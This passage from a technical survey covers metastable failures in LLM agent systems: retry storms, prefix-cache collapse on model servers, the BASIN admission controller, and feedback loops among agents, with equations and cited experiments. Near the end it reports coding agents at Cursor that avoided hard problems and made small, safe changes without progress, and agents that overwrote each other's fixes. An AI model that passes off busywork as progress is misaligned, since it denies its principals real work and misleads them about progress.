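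A hundred clients that retry every two seconds send 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the provider's limit of 15. But the original hundred requests already exceeded that limit and would take almost seven minutes to clear even if nobody retried. Pandey and Singh also don't report a run in which they restored the main provider or raised the limit to see whether the clients stayed stuck, so their test cannot show that the failure outlasts its trigger.

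It might have become one, depending on how the provider counts requests. If refused requests don't use up the allowance, 15 clients get their answers every minute and leave, and the wave ends within seven minutes. If refused requests do count, the clients could keep the allowance exhausted as long as they kept retrying, which would be a sustaining effect. Pandey and Singh seem to assume the second case, since they write that the limit never had a chance to recover.

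*Failure Atlas* (2026), their second account, describes a simulation in which 100 agents face a provider with the same limit. A momentary error led to synchronised retries, and 25% of requests failed permanently. If those requests failed because they ran out of attempts, their retries then stopped. In that case the failure harmed the tasks involved but was not metastable, because the wave of retries passed.

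Pandey and Singh say that longer, randomised waits ended the problem in their main experiment. But by then they had also replaced Gemini with a model from Anthropic, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

### Whether a model can read the error and wait

Fixed retry code reacts to an error number, while a model can read the message that comes with it, so agents might put less load on a struggling service than older clients do. For example, an error message in OpenAI's *How to handle rate limits* gives a limit of 20 requests a minute and a current rate of 24, from which a careful reader could work out how much to slow down.

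Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested how models respond to such messages. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They made a tool call fail with a rate-limit error in 24 scenarios and gave five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, different versions of the error text. An immediate retry would have succeeded, so the results mostly measure whether the model retried.

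| Error text | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause only | 5% |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause and an instruction to call a wrong tool first | 66% |
| The cause and an instruction to wait a few seconds, then call the named tool again | 88% |

When told to wait before retrying, the models usually ended their turn without retrying and left the task unfinished. They could only call tools, and had no clock or way to wait. Ending the turn would help an overloaded service, at least until users restarted their tasks. But the vague message and the instruction to call again both led the same models to retry, with no way to wait first.

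Xu and Wu recommend that tool developers name the call to repeat in their error messages, which is sensible advice for a brief rate limit. In a long overload it could do harm, because it makes agents retry when they would otherwise have stopped. Many agents may read the same message at once, so changing its wording could change the load from all of them. In a survey of 150 widely used MCP servers, 20 of the 30 suggestions attached to rate-limit errors were to wait and retry, and none named the call. Nobody yet knows how often the five models would have tried again if the repeated call had kept failing.

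Program code is better placed than the model to decide when to wait, and two designs from 2026 leave that decision to code. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out rules under which the software around a model waits if the service specifies a delay of a minute or less, and switches to another model or stops if the delay is longer. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a program that reads the remaining allowance from each reply and pauses agents before they reach the limit.

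When the model server is overloaded, the client library, the gateway and the framework control whether a request is retried, because the model can't process the error without another model call. The model can influence retries only when a tool fails, and even then the error reaches the model only after the layers beneath it have used up their own attempts.

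## How slow agent sessions can keep a model server slow

A model server can stay overloaded even if no layer of the agent system repeats a request. Lu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which agents make only the calls their tasks need, but each call takes more work because the server is already slow.

The extra work comes from every call resending the conversation. A server first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. In the coding sessions that Lu and colleagues replayed, the median prompt was 25,600 tokens and the median answer only 160. When the earlier text was in the prefix cache, prefill took as little as one-fiftieth of the work.

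The cache has a fixed size, and it needs room for the conversations of all open sessions, including those whose agents are waiting for a tool. The total length of these conversations is the working set. Slow service raises the number of open sessions, which makes the working set grow. If the working set outgrows the cache, the server discards the conversations that have gone unused longest. When the agents in those conversations return from their tools, the server has to process their whole conversations again, which delays every agent's calls and keeps sessions open even longer.

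No request has to fail or time out for this to happen, so limiting retries would not stop it.

### A surge of about 33 sessions

Lu and colleagues tested the loop with 216 recorded sessions from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The sessions contain 7,108 model calls, about 33 each. The server ran the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on SGLang, a program for serving language models, with one graphics processor (GPU) for prefill and one for decode. New sessions started at random times, averaging 3.3 a minute. At this load the server used about a twelfth of its prefill capacity and typically began to answer in 0.2 seconds.

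The researchers then raised the arrival rate for ten minutes. A 33% increase, or about 11 extra sessions, caused a slowdown that passed within twenty minutes. A 100% increase, or about 33 extra sessions, left the server degraded for the remaining hour of the run, even though arrivals had returned to 3.3 a minute.

| | Healthy server | After the 100% surge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompt text found in the cache (hit rate) | 0.95 | 0.27 |
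| Median wait for the first token | 0.2 seconds | about 60 seconds |
| Prompt text to compute, tokens a second | 2,500 | 28,000 to 35,000 |
| Goodput of sessions arriving in the next hour | 138 an hour | 17 an hour |

The server still completed 80% as many calls as in the run without a surge, even though goodput fell by about 88%. Lu and colleagues count a session towards goodput only if it takes at most four times as long as it would on an unloaded server and its text appears at an acceptable speed. Sessions that arrived after the surge took 1.8 to 6.1 times as long as in the run without one, so some finished too late to count. For users who can wait, the more serious problem was that the number of unfinished sessions kept rising.

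### Removing the leftover sessions

A second experiment tested whether the accumulated sessions kept the server slow. For ten minutes, the researchers added short sessions at four times the base rate. Each would have finished within five minutes on a healthy server. When the burst ended, about 110 sessions were open, 65 of them from the burst.

In one run, the researchers terminated all the burst sessions at that moment, and service returned to normal within two minutes. In the other, they let the burst sessions finish, which took up to 25 minutes more. By then the number of ordinary sessions had grown to 1.7 times its level in a run without a burst. The hit rate rose briefly as the last burst sessions left, then fell again, and forty minutes later the number of ordinary sessions was 2.4 times the no-burst level. Because the overload continued after every session that caused it had ended,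 this was a metastable failure and not just a long backlog.

The two-minute recovery applies to a server that had only begun to collapse. When the researchers intervened, the median wait was about nine seconds, compared with a minute in the surge experiment. A server that had been stuck for an hour might take much longer to recover.

Huang and Liu independently reproduced the same loop on vLLM, another serving program. Valse and Jannesari (2026), in *Inside the Trap*, tested both programs under rules they had fixed in advance. They sent 200 extra sessions within one minute, and in all 30 runs the hit rate then stayed at zero until the run ended about two hours later. All 30 matching runs without the burst stayed healthy. In a separate test at one load, the server always recovered from bursts of up to 40 sessions, always got stuck after bursts of 60 or more, and got stuck in one of three runs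 with a burst of 50. Their sessions used random text and artificial tool times, so the recorded sessions of Lu and colleagues are closer to real use. However, Valse and Jannesari repeated their tests, which Lu and colleagues did not do in their hardware experiments.

### Counting sessions in and out

Lu and colleagues explain the results with an equation for the number of open sessions, N. New sessions arrive at a rate λ. If the server completes X calls a minute and an average session needs K calls, then X/K sessions finish each minute. The number of open sessions changes by the difference:

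dN/dt = λ − X(N)/K

The rate of completed calls, X, depends on the number of open sessions, N, because sessions both create calls and compete for the cache. When few sessions are open, the agents' pace limits X. If an agent spends an average time g using tools between calls and a lightly loaded server takes a time L to answer, N agents complete N/(g + L) calls per unit of time, so each additional session raises X.

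When many sessions are open, the server's speed limits X. Suppose the server can process μ prompt tokens a second, the average prompt has P tokens, and the hit rate is h. Each call then requires (1 − h)P tokens of new computation, so prefill can complete at most μ/[(1 − h)P] calls a second. As N grows and the working set overfills the cache, h falls and so does this limit. Decode sets another limit, and the lowest of the three determines X. (Lu and colleagues smooth the transitions between them.)

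The published measurements are enough for a rough calculation. The test server's prefill stage could process about 31,000 tokens a second. Taking the median prompt in place of the average, and 33 calls per session, gives these limits:

| Hit rate | Tokens to compute per call | Calls a second | Sessions a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,280 | 24 | 44 |
| 0.80 | 5,120 | 6.1 | 11 |
| 0.27 | 18,700 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

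With a working cache, prefill could handle more than ten times the 3.3 sessions that arrived each minute. After the collapse, it could handle slightly fewer than 3.3. The average prompt is probably longer than the median, which would make capacity after the collapse even lower. By this estimate, sessions arrive faster than they finish when the cache hit rate falls below about one third.

### The point of no return

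The departure rate X(N)/K therefore rises with the number of open sessions, N, peaks, and then falls towards a low level at which the cache is almost useless. Any arrival rate between that low level and the peak equals the departure rate at two values of N.

The server is stable at the smaller value. If a few extra sessions arrive, departures rise above arrivals and N falls back. The larger value is unstable. If N is just below it, departures still exceed arrivals, and N falls back to the smaller value. If N is just above it, departures are below arrivals, so N grows, which lowers the hit rate and slows departures further. The server therefore recovers if N is below the larger value when a surge ends, as it was after the 33% surge, and stays slow if N is above it, as it was after the 100% surge.

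On the test hardware, the hit rate fell gradually from 0.95 to 0.80 as the working set grew, then dropped to about 0.3 when the working set reached roughly twice the size of the cache. The cache held 1.09 million tokens, so the drop came at about 85 conversations of median prompt length. Each run began with 42 open sessions, so this server could tolerate, very roughly, a doubling of that number.

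At a higher base load, the two crossing points are closer together and a smaller surge is enough. Lu and colleagues simulated a server with one prefill GPU and three decode GPUs. At half the load that would overload this server without a surge, a 300% surge caused a lasting failure. Close to the overload level, a 50% surge was enough, and on a server with one GPU of each kind, 25% was enough. In two records of real traffic at the cloud provider Alibaba, they found that the busiest ten minutes exceeded the hourly average by 16% to 49%. Normal fluctuations could therefore trigger the failure on a server running near its limit, but probably not on one at half load.

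Anything that keeps existing sessions open for longer also raises N, so it can trigger the failure without extra sessions. Valse and Jannesari made every tool call take 30 seconds longer for half an hour, without adding any sessions. In all three runs, the model server was still stuck at the end, more than an hour and a half after the tools had returned to normal. When the slowdown lasted only 15 minutes, one of three runs got stuck. An operator who investigated such a failure after the tools recovered would find them working normally and no added sessions to explain the problem.

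A slower GPU can start the same process. In *KAIROS*, Yuan, Chowdhury and Talati (2026) reduced a GPU's clock speed to save electricity while agent tasks kept arriving at a constant rate. Lowering it to 900 megahertz cut the server's energy use by about 30% and barely slowed its work. Below that, unfinished sessions accumulated until their conversations no longer fitted in memory, and the recomputation used more energy than the lower clock speed saved. They do not report raising the clock speed again to see whether the server recovered, so their experiment shows how the loop begins but not whether it persists.

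### Why more cache may not be enough

With a bigger cache, a server can handle more sessions before its hit rate collapses. In the model of Lu and colleagues, the collapse happens when the number of sessions, N, reaches about 1.9C/c, where C is the size of the cache and c is the average length of a conversation, so doubling the cache doubles that number. In their simulation of the server with three decode GPUs, they made the cache 40 times larger by adding ordinary computer memory. The highest load from which the server could recover after a 100% surge rose from 9 to 19.5 sessions a minute.

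If the operator uses the extra room to accept more traffic, though, the arrival rate may again fall between the server's low departure rate and its peak. Like the database in the first section, the server then depends on its cache to keep running. A larger cache can also make the backlog worse when the server fails. In one simulated failure, adding 125 gigabytes of cache memory multiplied the median wait for a first token by 3.3, to 335 seconds.

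More cache removes the danger only if another resource becomes the limit first. Suppose the decode stage runs out of memory while the cache still works well. Departures then stop rising, but they don't fall, so the server catches up once the surge is over. Decode memory fills when N reaches about D/(fc), where D is its size and f is the share of open sessions that the server is working on at a given moment. Comparing this with the point at which the hit rate collapses shows that the cache fails first if

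C ≲ D/(2f).

The test server had 1.09 million tokens of cache and 1.66 million of decode memory. By this rule, its cache fails first if the server is working on fewer than about 75% of the open sessions. Doubling the cache would lower that threshold to 38%.

Under this rule, adding decode GPUs increases D, which can make a safe server vulnerable to this loop. Slower tools have a similar effect by lowering f, since a session waiting for a tool uses no decode memory but still needs its place in the cache. A server whose decode memory fills first may have other problems. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) describes an instability in which requests outgrow the memory while the server is still answering them, so the server has to discard and restart them.

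Lu and colleagues tested a fuller version of the rule, which also accounts for processing speeds, on 36 simulated deployments with different numbers of GPUs, cache sizes and tool times. It identified all 17 deployments in which the cache failed first but wrongly flagged 8 of the 19 in which decode failed first, so it was right in 28 of the 36. For a warning test, false alarms are better than missed cache failures. But the simulator and the equation used the same figures for the resources each operation uses. The result therefore shows that a simple equation can reproduce a detailed simulation, but it doesn't show how well the equation would classify real servers.

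### Whether waiting agents limit the load

With a fixed group of agents, a slow server generally receives less work and recovers by itself, because agent sessions are closed-loop. *CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied large batches of agents that start together, as in model training or testing. The caches collapsed in these batches too. In one run, the inefficient phase took up more than 90% of the time, and recomputing lost text accounted for 49% of the total delay. The phase ended because agents finished and no new ones replaced them. In the equation, λ is zero for such a batch, so N can only fall.

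New sessions keep arriving at a public service, and Lu and colleagues simulated how these arrivals affect recovery. They ran a server that could sustain 12 sessions a minute at 6 a minute, then subjected it to a 300% surge for ten minutes. From the resulting state, they continued the simulation with different arrival rates. At 1.2 sessions a minute, the server recovered in all three repetitions. At 2.4 a minute, it stayed stuck in all three, although it had handled 6 a minute before the surge.

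The agents in these simulations waited for every answer, as described in the objection. Waiting limits how many calls each session makes per minute, but it doesn't reduce the total number it needs.

Unlike the simulated arrivals, people react to slow service. If users start fewer tasks, λ falls and the server may recover, but if they or a supervising program restart stalled tasks, λ rises. Which reaction is stronger probably depends on the service, and neither Lu and colleagues nor Valse and Jannesari tested this.

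### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats the hit rate as a function of how many sessions are open now, but the hit rate also depends on what happened earlier. In the simulations, a server that had collapsed had a hit rate of 0.26 to 0.37 with a working set 1.6 to 1.7 times the size of its cache. Servers that had never collapsed had hit rates of 0.81 to 0.93 at similar working sets. After a collapse, the cache contains the wrong text, so the server has to recompute conversations before it can reuse them. Reducing N to just below the crossing point may therefore not be enough for the server to recover.

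The equation also treats all sessions as average, which gives the wrong growth rate for the backlog in a severe failure. Valse and Jannesari examined 57 runs in which almost every call missed the cache. Sessions finished at 1.1 to 2 times the rate the equation predicts, which is the rate the server can manage with its cache turned off. The backlog grew only about two thirds as quickly as predicted.

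Calls from all sessions wait in one queue. As the queue grows, each session takes longer to get from one call to the next, so a larger share of the calls at the front come from sessions that started recently. Their conversations are still short and take little compute to process, and some of these sessions need only a few calls. The server finishes many small tasks while longer ones are delayed further.

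A stuck server may not recover even if arrivals are cut below the rate at which it is finishing sessions, for example to 12 a minute when it is finishing 14. Valse and Jannesari tried a cut to below that rate, but about 15% above what the server could complete without a cache. All three runs were still stuck an hour and three quarters later. With fewer new sessions arriving, the server ran out of calls that needed little computation and had to work on the long conversations that had been waiting. When they cut arrivals to 15% below the no-cache rate, the backlog shrank, but so slowly that all three servers were still stuck at the end.

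The bias depends on the kind of agent. In another test, nearly every session ran for exactly 20 calls, as it would for an agent with a fixed step limit, and stuck servers completed sessions at less than the no-cache rate. The results may not carry over exactly to Lu and colleagues' servers, which still found about 30% of their text in the cache after collapsing. But they suggest that operators should measure how much work a server can do without its cache before a collapse happens.

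### BASIN

Lu and colleagues designed a controller called BASIN to keep the number of open sessions below the crossing point. It combines four measures.

It first gives each session a fixed priority, equal to its arrival time plus a penalty of one second for every 30 tokens in the conversation's predicted peak length. A session with a predicted peak of 30,000 tokens gets a penalty of 1,000 seconds, and one with a peak of 90,000 gets 3,000, so the smaller session goes first unless it arrives more than 33 minutes after the larger one. This lets small tasks through quickly without letting them delay a large one forever. Sessions keep their priority when they return from a tool.

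BASIN also limits admission. It predicts each session's peak cache use from the text of the task and the length of the first prompt, and reserves that much space. When space runs short, new sessions wait until their reservations fit. The idea comes from Peter Denning's 1968 work on computers that became very slow because their programs together needed more memory than the machines had. The remedy was to run fewer programs at once.

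Third, BASIN borrows memory from decode GPUs, which often have some to spare. It keeps conversations there and copies them back to the prefill GPU when needed, which takes tens of milliseconds for 25,000 tokens. The decode GPUs can reclaim the memory at any time.

Finally, BASIN sheds load when sessions arrive faster than the server can complete them even at its maximum rate. The total number of open and waiting sessions must then grow, whatever order the server takes them in. Once the first session in the queue has waited 15 minutes, BASIN rejects waiting sessions, starting with the lowest priority.

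Even below that limit, a queue can take a long time to clear. If S sessions are waiting, λ new ones arrive each minute, and the server can complete at most M a minute, the queue lasts about S/(M − λ) minutes. With 100 sessions waiting and a maximum of 12 a minute, it clears in about 17 minutes if 6 new sessions arrive each minute, but takes 100 minutes if 11 do. Raising the maximum rate therefore matters as well as protecting the cache.

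### How much BASIN helped

BASIN's full design has run only in simulation. The simpler prototype that ran on real hardware had no size predictions, so it ordered sessions by arrival time and admitted them based on their current length.

Li, Zhang and colleagues' *Continuum* (2025) was the strongest competitor in the hardware tests. It keeps a session's conversation in GPU memory for a limited time while the session's tools run, and it serves older sessions first.

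| Test | Version of BASIN | Goodput |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: four surges on four H200 GPUs | Prototype | 1.20 to 1.70 times Continuum's; 2.35 to 3.59 times that of SGLang without a controller |
| Hardware: one surge on two H100 GPUs | Prototype | 56.7 sessions an hour, against 55.3 for Continuum |
| Simulation: six surges | Full design | 1.20 to 2.05 times that of the best other system |
| Simulation: BASIN started after the server was stuck | Full design | 301 sessions an hour, against 168 for Continuum and 109 without a controller |

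On the four H200 GPUs, the server without a controller got stuck in every test and completed only 28% to 54% of its sessions. Continuum avoided getting stuck in the three tests with Terminal-Bench sessions, but new sessions typically waited three to six minutes for their first call, compared with at most 18 seconds under the prototype. On the two H100 GPUs, the prototype gained almost nothing because decoding was the bottleneck and the server did not collapse even without a controller. In the last simulation, BASIN took 103 to 128 minutes to clear most of the backlog, so even a good controller does not make recovery quick if it starts late.

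Several earlier systems also limit how many agents compete for the cache. CONCUR, by Chen and colleagues, borrows its method from the congestion control that followed the Internet's collapse in the 1980s. It lets in two more agents at a time while less than 20% of the cache is in use, and halves the number of agents when use exceeds 50% and the hit rate is below 20%. With a batch of 256 on eight GPUs, this reduced the running time from 1,480 seconds to 362. *Scheduling Mixed RL Rollouts Beyond Prefix Locality* (2026) sets similar limits for agents in training, and raises throughput by 44% with the same Qwen model that Lu and colleagues used. *ThunderAgent* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as one program that the system can pause.

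In Lu and colleagues' hardware tests, these approaches had different weaknesses. ThunderAgent protected the cache in the Terminal-Bench tests by making new sessions wait a median of 26 minutes or more, and it got stuck when sessions were longer. CONCUR kept the hit rate high in most tests, but with the smallest cache it reacted only after the hit rate had fallen to 33%, and then recovered slowly. Lu and colleagues had to adapt both systems to their server, and they raised the hit rate at which CONCUR reacts from 20% to 70%, so the comparison may not show either system at its best.

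The simulated gains deserve more caution than the measured ones. In six Terminal-Bench tests that Lu and colleagues had not used to tune the simulator, simulated goodput was within 12% of the goodput measured on hardware. With longer coding sessions, it was within 11% for BASIN and three other systems, but 33% too high for ThunderAgent and 2.6 times the measured value for a combination of competing methods. Perfect size predictions would have raised BASIN's simulated goodput by a further 10% to 51%.

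## Loops between agents that do not show as overload

In the failures described so far, a system has more work than it can finish, and an operator can see long waits or a growing queue. Agents that share files, tasks or memory might also get stuck while every server has capacity to spare. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' account of metastable failure is broad enough to cover this. They explain how parts of a system that would each recover from a disturbance on their own can prevent one another from recovering.

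### Servers that kept waking and sleeping

The main example comes from the internal records of a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent the manager regular signals, called heartbeats. If the manager received no heartbeat from a server for too long, it treated the server as crashed, deactivated it and activated an idle one.

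One day some servers really did crash, and the rest took on their load. The overloaded servers were too busy to send heartbeats on time, so the manager put them to sleep as well. Servers went to sleep at once but took longer to wake, so in the meantime even fewer servers carried the load and more of them missed heartbeats. By the time the replacements started, the old servers were asleep and the new ones were overloaded too.

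The number of active servers kept rising and falling after the crashed servers had recovered. Lost messages and queueing delays did not contribute, and neither the manager's code nor the servers' code looked wrong on its own.

### Distance from a good state

Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe such incidents in general with a potential function, a number that measures how far one part of a system is from a good state. The number is zero in a good state and positive otherwise, and the part's own actions can lower it but never raise it. For the cluster manager, it is how many more servers the manager needs beyond those it counts as active. For the servers, it is how many more of them must be active before all of them can send heartbeats on time.

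The same idea applies to the simulated retry storm from the first section, in which 30 new requests per step reach a server that can handle 35. The server's distance from a good state is the number of queued requests beyond the 35 it can handle in the next step, so a queue of 50 gives a distance of 15. The clients' distance is the number of unanswered requests beyond 20. That threshold is the server's spare capacity of five requests per step multiplied by the four steps before a client retries.

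The server and the clients can each recover if the other works normally. The server clears its queue when it receives fewer than 35 requests and retries per step, and the clients catch up when they get useful answers faster than they send new requests. After a large surge, neither happens, because retries keep the queue long and the server spends much of its capacity on retries of requests it has already answered. Answering those retries doesn't help the clients catch up.

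Farahbakhsh and colleagues call this kind of cycle a metastable fault. Each part's attempt to recover can push the next part out of a good state or keep it out. The definition also requires that the parts could all settle together if nothing disturbed them, since otherwise the design would simply be wrong. A metastable failure occurs when the parts keep leaving their good states even though conditions outside the system are back to normal.

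The fault is always present in the design, but whether it causes a failure depends on the order and timing of actions. Queues, timers and the operating system all influence the order and timing, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues together call them the "scheduler". In the retry storm, the server handles requests in order of arrival, so old retries delay new requests. A server that kept new requests in a separate queue and answered them first could recover from the same surge with the same clients.

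Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a system that fits their model cannot have a metastable failure without such a cycle. To use this result, an engineer must know every action each part can take and how those actions affect the other parts. That is manageable for a cluster manager with two commands, but much harder for an agent that can run any terminal command.

### Delaying the actions that disturb others

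The paper's design rule is to take disturbing actions tentatively and defer them until the rest of the system has settled. In the gaming cluster, waking a server helps the others and putting one to sleep disturbs them. The redesigned manager therefore wakes a replacement first and delays putting the silent server to sleep. The delay must be longer than the time it takes to wake a server plus the heartbeat timeout, because replacements for different servers may start up to one timeout apart. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10 seconds, a silent server keeps running for more than 70 seconds. If no idle server is available, the manager leaves the silent one running and tries again later.

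Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved, without assuming that overloaded servers miss heartbeats, that this manager recovers once the crashes stop. Not needing that assumption is valuable because designers often cannot foresee what will complete a feedback loop. In another incident they cite, the loop involved temperature, which few load balancer designers would have thought to model. The air conditioning failed and a server overheated. One program put the server to sleep, and another treated it as idle and gave it more work, which kept it hot.

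The proof covers a simplified cluster in which overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. Farahbakhsh and colleagues do not report running the new manager on the platform itself.

Sometimes engineers can remove the cycle instead. In the database example from the first section, the cache stays empty because requests to the overloaded database time out. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the web server choose some requests at random and wait for them without a timeout. The answers to those requests would then always reach the cache and refill it.

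### Two agents that repair each other's repairs

Applying this account to agents means looking at what they share. *Position* (2026), a paper on agents working at the same time, distinguishes an agent's own state, such as its conversation, from files and mailboxes that other agents can change. An agent may read a shared file, make a plan, and act on that plan after another agent has changed the file.

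Suppose one agent maintains a shop's order program and another maintains its billing program. Both programs must use the same name for a data field, either "customer" or "client". Tests run every hour, and when the names differ, each agent reads the other's program and changes its own to match. At 9:50, a person renames the field in the order program and makes no further changes.

| Test run | Name in order program | Name in billing program | Result |
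|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | customer | customer | Pass |
| 10:00 | client | customer | Fail |
| 11:00 | customer | client | Fail |
| 12:00 | client | customer | Fail |

After the failed test at 10:00, each agent copies the name that the other is about to abandon. The names swap, the next test fails, and both agents start again. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' terms, an agent's distance from a good state is zero if its program's name matches the name it last read in the other program, and one if they differ. The agent's own edit lowers the distance to zero, and the other agent's edit raises it back to one.

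Two small edits an hour overload nothing. Both agents also finish a repair every hour, so a count of completed tasks would look healthy.

This loop is metastable because the programs worked before the person's edit, and the agents' own repairs keep the tests failing after the edit is over. If someone paused either agent for an hour, the other would fix the problem with one edit. Testing each agent separately would therefore reveal nothing wrong.

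A bug in one agent is different because that agent can loop by itself. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit in 47 of them. One program kept calling its model for as long as the model's responses included web search requests. Contradictory instructions would not cause a metastable failure either, because no state of the programs could satisfy both instructions. For example, if someone had told one agent always to use "customer" and the other always to use "client", they would undo each other's work forever.

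Following the design rule, the billing agent could wait until two test runs in a row had failed. The order agent would then repair the mismatch after 10:00, the 11:00 test would pass, and the billing agent would have nothing to do. If the order agent were out of service, the billing agent could still act.

Another remedy is to reject an edit if the other program has changed since the agent read it. The company Cursor first used locks on a file in which agents claimed tasks, so that only one agent at a time could change it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then adopted a check similar to this remedy (Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Rejecting every such edit can also waste work. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that most overlapping changes do not affect an agent's plan, as when another agent adds a line to a log, and that the model can judge which ones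 matter.

Real agents might escape the loop by accident, since one slow repair would disrupt the timing. They might also notice the pattern in the edit history, but memory alone may not be enough. *DPBench* (2026) tested language-model agents that competed for shared resources at the same moment and could deadlock, each waiting for something another held. Remembering earlier rounds made no detectable difference. Prompts eliminated the deadlocks when they set an order for taking resources or made the agents behave differently from one another.

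Shared tasks could produce a loop like the one at the gaming platform. A supervising program might give a task to a new agent whenever the current one reports late, and the transfers might make other agents late.

A wrong note that stays in shared memory until someone deletes it is lasting damage, not a loop. If the agents write it again after it is deleted, they are sustaining the error themselves, and that is a loop.

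### Opinions that stayed changed

The closest experimental evidence involves agents that copy one another's opinions but make no repairs. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents choose between two opposing opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw all the others' current opinions and stated its own. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers then added stubborn agents that never changed their answer, and later removed them.

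Groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B that began evenly divided between gender self-identification and biological sex classification settled on self-identification. In the experiment with stubborn agents, 35 of them moved a group to biological sex classification, and the group stayed there after they were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, a group returned to its original opinion after the stubborn agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

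De Marzo and colleagues explain the difference with a formula for the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion:

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own preference. A group can stay on the opinion it does not prefer if β is greater than 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

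If β is 2, for example, the limit for h is about 0.27. An agent with that preference would choose its favoured opinion about 74% of the time in an evenly divided group. A group returns to its favoured opinion if its preference is stronger than this, and can otherwise get stuck on the other one.

By this calculation, a group of agents running Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on the less favoured opinion in more than 60% of about 100 opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. In tests of nine models, almost every agent in a group started with the less favoured opinion, and the formula correctly separated the pairs where the group stayed there from those where it returned to the favoured one.

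This meets most of the definition of a metastable failure, since the disturbance had ended and the agents' own conformity kept the group in its new state. Whether that state was degraded depends on the opinions involved. One pair was cats against dogs, where neither choice is clearly worse. The agents also had no tools and no task beyond choosing an answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about repair loops.

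Groups seem to recover from smaller disturbances. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, a 2026 study of how agents settle on a shared label, forced one agent to give a different label once after its group had agreed. Across 81 trials, this added about one round of disagreement on average, and no group switched to the new label. The two results are compatible because one dissenting answer is a much weaker disturbance than 35 permanent dissenters.

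*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that groups of models in a long exchange drifted towards similar text. When the researchers repeatedly added unrelated passages to the prompts, the groups moved away from this bad state only briefly. But the groups had reached it without any disturbance, so there was no trigger and no healthy state to return to.

### Loops among working agents

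*Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 series of case studies, describes a much longer loop. In one test, a person told two agents to reply whenever the other posted. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, far too few to overload a model server. However, the agents were still following the person's instruction. In another test, an agent mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but it resolved the confusion and ended the exchange after about six minutes.

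The researchers thought of these tests after an apparent loop alarmed the agents' owner, who shut one agent down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. When agents seem caught in a long exchange, it is therefore worth checking whether outside input is keeping it going.

Two software projects more closely resembled the hypothetical pair of coding agents. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that all hit the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel. Each fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes. They made progress again after Carlini changed the tests so that they could work on different files. At Cursor, Lin found that agents of equal status avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes for long periods without progress, even after the company had replaced the locks. Cursor solved most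 of the problem by having some agents plan and others carry out tasks.

In both projects, agents stayed busy without making progress. Neither Carlini nor Lin describes a temporary disturbance that started the pattern. The cause was a lasting fault in how the work was divided, and the engineers ended the pattern by reorganising the work.

Edit records alone can make routine work look like conflict. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, found that automatic editing programs (bots) on the English Wikipedia had each undone other bots' edits an average of 105 times over ten years. They interpreted this as conflict, which sometimes lasted for years. Geiger and Halfaker (2018), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined the reasons for such edits and found that the great majority were routine and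 even cooperative work.

### The observation that would count

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, group feedback loops, cycles, chaos and abrupt shifts into one class of risk called destabilising dynamics. Their best-known example is the flash crash of 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and fast trading programs made the fall worse. They warn that agents built on the same few models may react to the same signal in the same way at the same time. The two hypothetical coding agents keep swapping names only if they act in sync like this.

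Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on these dynamics has used small, abstract games and simple learning programs, and they knew of no chaotic behaviour in the most advanced AI systems of early 2025. Their suggested safeguards include enforced pauses, a return to earlier strategies, and limits on how many agents interact. A pause would help the two coding agents only if they did not restart together; otherwise they would resume swapping names.

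None of these works shows tool-using agents whose repairs kept undoing one another after a disturbance had ended. To demonstrate this, researchers would need to take a group of agents that is working normally, briefly alter a shared file or memory, and then fully reverse the change. The group would have to stay in a bad pattern for much longer than one agent needs to make the repair, and recover when the researchers paused one of its members.

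*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes a suitable comparison, which introduces a known change into shared memory and measures recovery against matched runs without it. *Modeling Metastability*, the earlier paper by Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and others, similarly defines a metastable failure as a permanent difference between disturbed and undisturbed copies of a system. Language models vary from run to run, so researchers would need more than one pair of runs. They would also have to measure how much of the agents' work survives, for example by counting passing tests and undone edits, because the number of requests and completed tasks could look normal throughout.

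## Calculating whether a system can get stuck

Before disturbing a real system, an engineer can often work out whether an overload could persist. The quickest calculation needs a few numbers and takes a minute, while a stress test can take a day or more to set up and run. These methods mostly concern overload, so they would probably miss a loop like the one where two coding agents kept changing a field name back and forth.

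### Bounds from load and amplification

Huang and colleagues prove several bounds on when a metastable failure can happen. They compare a system's normal load and capacity with the size of the trigger and the amplification factor.

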